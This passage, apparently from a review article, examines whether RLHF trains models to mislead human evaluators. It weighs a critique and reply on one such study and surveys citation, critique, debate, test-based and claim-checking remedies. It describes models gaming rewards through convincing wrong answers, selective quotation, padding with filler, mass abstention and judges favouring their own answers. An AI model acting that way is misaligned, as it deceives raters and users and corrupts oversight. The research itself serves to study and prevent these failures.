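The ablation is strong evidence that the missing passage kept accuracy low, but weaker evidence about misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and they write elsewhere that it was entirely due to the missing text. But by their definition, it didn't return when the ablation left the text out again, so the new model or the new prompts must have played a part. They didn't test those two changes separately, and they argue that the original result is fragile whichever one was responsible.

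The new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. If the checker was still running in the ablation, the reward model could have penalised invented quotations without seeing the passage.

A model can also become more misleading without becoming less accurate. In the original study, accuracy barely changed while evaluators approved more wrong answers. The same could have happened in the ablation, or among the 28% of answers still wrong in the full rerun. Chandna and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming runs, partly because each run with full passages used eight expensive processors for about three days.

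They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they question how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on the judgements of paid annotators.

### The original team's reply

The critique also appeared on an online forum, with a reply from the original team. The team described the study as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a system that researchers build to study a problem. They said flaws in the reward models were "an intrinsic part of the design", but deception was not. They had neither prompted the models to deceive nor trained them on examples of deception, and no reward function explicitly favoured it. They argued that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since ordinary human preference models can be exploited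 too.

They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every answer, as some earlier studies had done. As for the shortened passages, they said popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories can. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but added that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

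### How far each side's evidence goes

The human measurements hold even if the critique is correct. The evaluators had the full passage, and they approved many more wrong answers after the model's training. The dispute is over whether that training resembles normal practice.

The reply is persuasive about intention, since nobody asked the models to mislead anyone. But the effect of an argument may not depend much on its purpose. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges. Attaching an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer made them reject it 12.7 percentage points less often on average, and a deliberately persuasive explanation had almost the same effect, at 12.5 points. Two of the judges instead rejected more wrong answers.

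The reply is less persuasive about realism. A person with three minutes and a long passage can look up at least one quotation, while the reward model couldn't look up any. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the evaluators' verdicts were right only 57% to 59% of the time before training. The stronger objection is that Wen and colleagues presented their work as a study of "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with experiments whose rewards were designed to be exploited. That description would not lead a reader to expect a reward model that never saw the passage.

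Later work supports the critics' view that the missing passage matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three AI judges on whether claims agreed with a source. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so chance was 50%. The judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source and between 78% and 80% with it, so even the most expensive judge did worse without the source than the weakest did with it. In a separate test, a system became less accurate after revising its answers on the advice of a judge that lacked the source.

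But a judge can have all the information it needs and still approve convincing errors. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. Each problem contained everything needed to check an answer, and the model could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out. During training, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, and the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. A control run rewarded for exact answers showed no such rise. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged, it approved only about 1% of wrong answers.

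Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning step by step when it answered, to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84%, and approval exceeded it by only about 9 points after training. The judges were AI models rather than people. Still, the experiment shows that giving a judge the evidence may not be enough if the judge doesn't use it.

The original study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a judge can't check an answer, and the rerun suggests that the same method can make a model more accurate when the judge has the evidence. A rater who compares two answers about clarithromycin is closer to the first case unless they read the drug label, which puts them closer to the second. Neither experiment measured how often the training of commercial models resembles each case.

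### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The decisive experiment would combine the critics' training with the original human study. Researchers would train four versions of one starting model on one set of prompts, two with complete passages and two with cut ones. In each pair, one version's reward model would receive the complete passage and the other's would receive none of it. Evaluators would have the passage and three minutes to judge each answer, as in the original study, and would not know which version wrote it.

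If false approval rose even when both models had the complete passage, the original claim would hold for well-constructed training. If it rose only when the reward model lacked the complete passage, the critics would be right that the fault produced the effect. The researchers should compare each trained version with the starting model on questions that both got wrong. They should also repeat each training run several times, because in one of Zhou's experiments false approval rose in three of five otherwise identical runs.

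About 400 shared errors per comparison would usually be enough to detect a rise of 10 percentage points. At 72% accuracy, a model makes 400 errors in about 1,400 questions. Evaluators would also need to see a similar number of right answers. Judging four trained versions, plus the starting model on both cut and complete passages, would take about 240 hours for one set of training runs. The entire original human study took 150 hours.

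This would establish the cause, but not how common the problem is in commercial training. For that, developers would have to report how often their raters and reward models have the sources needed to check an answer.

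## Adding evidence and fact checks where raters cannot judge

When raters miss a certain kind of error, a developer can help them notice it with quoted sources, written critiques or debates. The developer can instead reward accuracy with exact answers, program tests or automated claim checks, which don't depend on anyone's preference. Raters can then judge tone and usefulness.

In the worked example, making non-specialists cite a source might raise their detection rate on the clarithromycin question from 20% to 80%. At λ = 1, that would reduce the share of false answers after training from 28.3% to 5.5%.

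### Answers that quote their sources

In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT by giving GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model searched, saved passages from the pages it opened, and wrote an answer that cited them. It learned to do this by imitating people. A reward model trained on about 21,500 comparisons chose the best of up to 64 answers.

Raters only had to decide whether the saved passages supported each claim, without researching the question themselves. They preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative.

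A year later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained GopherCite to support each answer with a quotation, and restricted its output so that each quotation matched the source word for word. Raters found the answer plausible and well supported for 80% of a set of factual search questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

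The method works only if the model can find a source and the rater reads it, so it can't help with facts that nobody has written down.

### Why a genuine quotation can support a false answer

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The source correctly says that the novel came out in 1949, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, though he had written it by 1948. The quotation is real and true, but it is about when the novel was published.

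A source can also be wrong, out of date or not meant literally. When GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. And a model can quote selectively. Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable model might cite whatever sources raters would find convincing, even if the evidence as a whole pointed the other way.

A false answer about taking clarithromycin with simvastatin could accurately quote one page saying that clarithromycin stops bacteria from making proteins and another saying that simvastatin blocks an enzyme the liver uses to make cholesterol. Neither page would mention CYP3A4, the enzyme through which the two drugs interact. A rater who checked both quotations would find nothing wrong with them, because the error is in what the answer omits.

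Faithfulness to a source and correctness therefore need separate judgements. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, had one annotator mark whether each sentence of an answer matched the supplied documents. A second annotator, who could search the web, then marked whether the sentence was true and briefly explained why. The researchers trained a reward model to first judge whether a sentence matched the documents, reason about what that implied, and then judge whether the sentence was true.

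It found errors better than the alternatives did, but still not well. Given the answers to one question, usually four, it picked out the worst one 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a reward model trained only on the correctness of each sentence and about 25% for guessing.

Even so, it helped in training when Ma and colleagues combined it with a separate reward for usefulness. The number of answers with no false sentences rose from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult questions, and from 66 to 86 on 100 questions from a public collection. Training on the usefulness reward alone gave 53 and 76. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and with so few questions, a difference of six could easily be chance.

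### Critiques written by a model

A critique points the rater to a possible error. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to describe flaws in summaries. Raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. The models could also recognise some bad summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them, so a critique can leave out problems that the model can detect.

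McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using RLHF to train a critic model. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the people who later rated the critiques knew which errors to look for. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human-written ones 63% of the time.

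The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Having people check the critic's objections matters more as answers improve, because a larger share of those objections will be mistaken. For example, if 5% of claims are false, and a critic objects to 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, about 70% of its objections will be mistaken. A rater who trusted them all would reject many true claims.

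The largest recent gain came when critics supplied evidence with their objections, as in the audits in Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact* experiment. A critic of the clarithromycin answer would need to do little more than name CYP3A4 and quote the relevant line of the drug label. Kumar and colleagues found that a critic without the source may do harm.

### Debate

A single model arguing for its own answer shows the rater only one side. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments before a judge decides. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

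*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the passage, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations, and a program checked the quotations against the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

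In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who did have the passage but heard only one side were right less than 60% of the time, even before the model's training. The two studies differ in models, time limits and choice of questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding an opponent. But the difference fits the idea that raters do better when somebody has a reason to point out the flaw.

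Debate helps most when the debaters can show the judge something the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when the judge lacked skill rather than information.

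In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with judges who held strong prior beliefs. On claims about COVID-19, judges who heard two AI advisers debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard a single adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained much more than sceptical ones.

A debate can't lead to the right answer if both answers being debated are wrong, and it also relies on one debater knowing the truth. If neither model had learned about CYP3A4, the outcome of the debate about clarithromycin would depend on which side argued better.

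### Exact answers and program tests

For some questions, a program can check the model's work. The developer collects questions with known answers, and the program compares the model's answers with them or runs the model's code on tests. A confident tone then does not raise the reward for a wrong answer, which is why Wen and colleagues used such rewards in their control runs.

Tests catch only the errors they cover. Suppose a faulty program has a 10% chance of failing any given test, independently of the others. It has an 81% chance of passing two tests, but only about a 3% chance of passing 34, the average number in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Their main programming run used two easy tests, which catch even fewer faulty programs than this calculation suggests, because many bugs appear only on unusual inputs.

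A program that compares answers may also reject a right answer in unfamiliar wording or accept an incomplete answer. It also rewards guessing unless the developer sets a separate reward value for abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did in TruthRL.

A developer could apply this method to the clarithromycin question by taking thousands of drug pairs from official labels and asking the model whether each pair interacts, yes or no. Training would then push the model to learn which drugs interact. But "Yes, because both drugs are antibiotics" would earn the full reward even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks only the first word. Patients need the explanation too, and a program can't grade it by matching it word for word against a reference.

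### Checking a long answer claim by claim

To reward accuracy in a long answer, a developer can have one model split it into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and have another model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The reward then depends on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims.

The choice of function matters a lot. Suppose an answer about clarithromycin and simvastatin makes ten claims, eight supported and two false. A model could add ten true statements that don't bear on the question, such as that simvastatin comes as a tablet and that clarithromycin is an antibiotic, or it could cut the original answer down to its single safest relevant claim.

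| | Original | Padded | Cut to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total claims, T | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Supported claims, S | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| False claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| S/T | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| S/(1 + T) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| F1 with a target of 20 supported claims | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Supported and relevant claims, divided by T | 80% | 40% | 100% |

Padding improves the first three scores even though the answer contains the same two falsehoods and is harder to read. The plain share, S/T, rewards cutting even more. Adding 1 to the denominator penalises very short answers but rewards padding. F1 is the harmonic mean of S/T and progress towards a target number of supported claims, and padding raises both.

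The last row gives no credit for irrelevant claims but still counts them in the total, so padding lowers the score. It still favours the shortest answer, so a developer would need another reward for completeness. All of these scores also weight every false claim equally, so falsely saying that patients can take both drugs at their usual doses would lower the score no more than giving a wrong approval date.

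### Five factuality methods on a common test

The function S/(1 + T) comes from FactGRPO, one of five published methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt and compared:

- FLAME, from Lin and colleagues, has the model write several answers to each factual question and trains it to prefer those with a larger share of supported claims.
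- FactAlign uses automatic fact checks to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a right short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, plus rewards for format and factual reasoning.
- FactGRPO rewards S/(1 + T), with additional terms for detail and relevance.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and varies the reward accordingly.

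#### Repeating the published results

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method in its original setting. None reproduced in full.

FLAME's gain in accuracy was smaller in the replication. On biographies, it beat ordinary preference training by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original. The claim that FLAME was no less helpful did not hold up. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FLAME's developers had not released their reward models, so the replication used replacements, which may explain part of the difference.

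FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1 than its starting model. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model themselves, without the general conversation data used in the original training, the score fell by 2.6 points.

KnowRL's released model also reproduced its published gain on a set of hard factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the score counted only the questions the model answered, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. Out of 500 questions, it answered nine correctly before training and two afterwards.

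FactGRPO raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 1.1 points, compared with a published gain of 21, but this run used only about a tenth of the original training. FAITH gained 0.33 points on average, while the comparable version in the original gained 1.20. Its rewards were meant to teach the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model almost never did.

#### The same model and the same tests

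Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and scored the results in one way. The biography columns show claims per answer and the share that an automatic checker accepted, before and after it discounted irrelevant claims:

| Training | Right on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
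| None added | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two improvements over the starting model were statistically significant. FactGRPO raised the F1 score on biographies by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were excluded. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because its biographies averaged only three words.

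The average biography written by FAITH's model shrank from 274 words to three during the imitation stage, when the model learned from short quiz answers, and stayed at that length during reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues say that FAITH's reward favors short answers, since its reward model accepts an answer that forms only part of the reference answer. But their measurements suggest that the imitation stage caused the shortening.

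FactGRPO's reward favors filler, meaning true claims that don't address the prompt. Biographies with more filler received higher rewards on average. The reward formula included a relevance term, but it was too small to matter, and training without it produced much the same model. Still, the model did not visibly learn to exploit this flaw during the short training run. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, which is at the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that produced long biographies.

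The rewards also ranked the models' answers differently. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's rewards scored their own model's answers highest, and FactGRPO's did so only because every other model failed its format check. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, although none of the benchmarks did. If all five rewards had measured accuracy well, their rankings should have matched much more often.

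#### How far to trust the checker

The comparison depends on an imperfect automatic checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of a web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points, a larger effect than any of the methods had, and the ranking of the methods changed.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on such a checker would rarely favour a false claim, but it would often penalise a true one for being obscure. A model could therefore learn to leave out obscure facts such as rare drug interactions.

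Each method had only one training run on a fairly small model, and the training adjusted a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. The results are strong evidence that these rewards have loopholes and that published scores can hide them, but weaker evidence that the methods would fail with their full training budgets.

### Correcting preferences that favour a falsehood

A developer can also keep the comparisons and correct those in which a false answer won. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in a public set of comparisons as factual or hallucinated. If the winning answer was hallucinated and the losing one was factual, they made the factual answer the winner. They then trained with a version of DPO that pushes the model more strongly toward the winning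 answer when only one of the two is factual.

Ordinary DPO raised the rate of hallucinated answers in five of the seven models tested, which supports the worry that training on preferences alone can reward falsehoods. The corrected method gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. Qwen3-8B improved the most, falling from 42.4% before training to 8.4% with the corrected method, compared with 30.2% with ordinary DPO. The smaller Gemma model's rate rose under both methods, from 9.8% to 11.6% with the corrected method and to 14.2% with ordinary DPO.

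GPT-4o-mini both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a model that had learned GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have looked more accurate than it was. TruthfulQA, which has its own answers, provides some independent evidence of improvement. The largest model's score on one of the benchmark's multiple-choice measures rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

Swapping helps only when the labeller detects the error. If it also treats as true the claim that clarithromycin leaves simvastatin levels unchanged, it may mark the false answer factual and the true one hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues' method would then reverse a pharmacist's correct choice. An AI labeller is also likely to repeat the mistake on every comparison about those two drugs, whereas human raters make more varied mistakes, which partly cancel out.

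### Whether AI judges can replace people

Claim checks and corrected labels use AI judges where a source can settle the question. Questions with no quick check, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing, are harder.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on that kind of question. An AI model wrote AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each pair scored at least two points apart by a researcher who was strongly confident about both.

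The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so only Fable 5 was arguably better than chance, and just barely. The lowest score was about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

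Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

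The human labels are also unreliable. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, and discussion didn't raise that figure overall. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgements that the researcher held with strong confidence, and 77% only when a two-point difference was required. Partners deferring to each other can't explain the higher agreement, because researchers were always compared with those from a different discussion.

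The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each batch of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that these resources were enough for a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the test measures whether a model agrees with the researchers, not whether their preferred proposals would have led to better research, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them even if it was right.

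Results from medicine are mixed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave AI judges the same pairs of answers that clinical specialists had compared. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest, and they reported larger differences between tools than the specialists did. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.2). A developer could reasonably use such judges to find a clear winner, but a training reward also has to get smaller differences right. A model trained against a judge that favours its own style would learn that style.

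### Matching the check to the question

AI judges are therefore most useful when they can show a person the evidence. They help least when nobody can verify either their judgement or that of the person they replace. The last two rows of the table cover questions that have no dependable check.

| Kind of question | Suitable method | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge, such as the length of a leap year | Ordinary raters | Popular misconceptions |
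| Summaries and questions about a supplied text | Raters and a reward model that both have the whole text; a quotation for each claim | Quotations that are real but selective |
| Mathematics and programming | Exact answers; many tests, including unusual inputs | Errors that no test covers |
| Specialist facts in a reliable reference, such as clarithromycin with simvastatin | Raters who must cite the source; specialists; exact answers taken from the reference | Outdated references; true answers with false explanations |
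| Long factual answers, such as biographies | Claim checks that count only relevant claims, with a separate reward for completeness | Filler, very short answers, and rejection of obscure truths |
| Facts that change, such as polling station hours | A search at the time of the question, with a dated source | Training labels that were true when raters gave them |
| Disputed or technical research findings | Specialists who review evidence collected by AI; debate | Mistakes that the specialist and the AI share |
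| Facts with no accessible record, such as a stranger's birthday | No check of the answer; a reward for abstaining | Confident guesses that nobody can refute |
| Forecasts and the value of untested research | No check until the outcome is known; several experts' views, with their disagreements recorded | Training towards whatever the experts happen to favour |
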